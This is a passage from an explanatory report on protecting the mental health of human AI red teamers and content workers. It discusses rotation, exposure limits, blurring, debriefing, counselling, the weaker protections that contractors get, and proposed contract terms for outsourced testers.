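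Rotation spreads the exposure and gives each tester some milder work. The case for it comes from social work, where researchers recommended varied caseloads to prevent compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy caused by the job. Pendse and colleagues suggest the same for red teams but don't test it.

Rotating testers can make it harder to use their expertise. Kim's participants used their own experiences of discrimination to write prompts that an outsider might not think of, so a manager may be tempted to give every such test to the same person. But a red teamer interviewed by Zhang and colleagues warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group can have long-term effects. It would be better to recruit several people from the group and let all of them test other things too.

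Limits on exposure have some statistical support. Zhang and colleagues found that people who worked with content for longer without a break slept worse, with a correlation of 0.43. The length of these stretches accounts for about 18% of the variation in sleep, and most of the respondents weren't red teamers. The red teamers' median unbroken stretch was 1.5 hours, so a 90-minute cap would change nothing for about half of them. Kim's participants were upset after only 45 minutes, which suggests that a cap limits total exposure but doesn't prevent distress. A cap costs little, however, and works best if managers don't also judge testers by how much they get through.

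Blurring, greyscale and muted sound make pictures and video easier to bear. Zhang and colleagues found that content workers with longer unbroken exposure rated blurring and face-blocking as more useful, but the researchers asked only for opinions and didn't measure distress with and without the tools. Kim and colleagues cite research on image moderation in which greyscale reduced the burden without impairing people's judgement, while too much blurring interfered with it. Testers need to see enough detail to judge, for example, whether an image shows a real injury.

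In text-first review, the tester reads a description or transcript before deciding whether to open the image or recording. Participants in the virtual-reality experiment had weaker stress reactions to a text-only character, which gives this practice some indirect support. Text-first review doesn't help people whose distressing material is already text, as it was for Kim's participants.

Prepared prompts can help with testers' feeling of responsibility, which blurring can't. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to run a ready-made list and think, "I didn't come up with this." Automating the attacks could help further, but somebody still has to read the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) warns in its ethics statement that those reviewers face exposure similar to that of manual testers. Pendse and colleagues write that if software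 handles the ordinary cases, people may be left with the strangest and worst ones.

Debriefing helps a tester step out of the role. Actors use "de-roling" routines to separate themselves from a character. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers could use a separate computer profile for the work, then talk with coworkers about how it felt as well as what they found. They also cite a study of moderators in which talking to coworkers was associated with lower distress.

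This advice is reasonable, but little evidence supports it. Kim and colleagues gave their participants the last questionnaires before offering a five-minute breathing exercise and then interviewing and debriefing them, so their data can't show whether any of this helped. Talking with colleagues can also spread the distress, so it makes sense to ask before describing an image to someone.

Counselling comes last because it treats harm that the other measures failed to prevent. In the study of moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, having access to mental health services was associated with lower distress, but using them wasn't. Counselling may still help, because the people who seek it are often the most distressed to begin with. Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues said they had access to professional support, and 72% had used it, including five of the nine red teamers.

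Some people avoid counselling because they fear that the counsellor will report to their employer or be traumatised by what they describe. A service that is independent of the employer, confidential and familiar with this kind of work would address both fears. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who call a red-teaming event safe because nobody visited the on-call therapists, since people may need help but not ask for it.

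### Why contractors get less

Contractors usually lack sick pay and lose money during every unpaid break. If symptoms appear three months later, they may have no employer to turn to. One interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that well-being sessions "are not for vendors", meaning staff of outside firms. Pendse and colleagues describe a contract moderator who had to ask full-time coworkers for money to see her psychiatrist.

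The gap isn't universal. Full-time contractors, about a fifth of the sample, were among the groups in which every respondent reported access to professional support. But Zhang and colleagues recruited largely through technology companies and their vendors, and firms that neglect their workers are probably less likely to pass on a survey about well-being. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on American data workers, criticizes the lack of mental health protections, though the union has an interest in showing that these workers need representation.

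Work outsourced through several companies can end up with people who have very little bargaining power. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported on outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. They weren't red teamers, but a client that buys red teaming through a vendor could likewise end up knowing little about its testers.

A client can put most of the protections into the contract. These terms are a proposal that combines the measures above:

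| Subject | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Warning | The client describes the material and the roles before the tester signs |
| Refusal | The tester may decline a topic or stop a session, with full pay for that session and no loss of later work |
| Limits | No more than 90 minutes of distressing material at a stretch, and an agreed weekly maximum |
| Debriefing | Paid time after each distressing session |
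| Counselling | Confidential sessions with an independent provider, until six months after the work ends |
| Secrecy | The tester may tell a therapist, other testers on the project and the authorities how the work affected them |
| Subcontractors | The vendor gives everyone it engages the same terms, and the client pays for them |

The six-month period is a judgement. Kim and colleagues gave participants a contact for free counselling for one week, but warn that reactions may emerge later. Pendse and colleagues suggest that ordinary nondisclosure agreements may not cover a tester's feelings, but the secrecy term is still useful because few freelancers would risk a lawsuit by relying on that.

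These terms would cost the bank little. Its persuasive writer might spend days pretending to be a customer who is in debt and thinking of suicide. If 20 sessions in the bank's $20,000 contract with hourly experts involve distressing role-play, half an hour of paid debriefing after each would add ten hours. At $100 an hour, that comes to $1,000, or 5% more on the bill, before any counselling.

The right to refuse a topic is the hardest term to enforce, because a vendor can stop offering work to anyone who uses it. The client can ask the vendor how many testers declined a topic and whether they got further assignments. If hundreds of people have worked on abuse and suicide for months and none has declined a topic, they probably don't believe they can.
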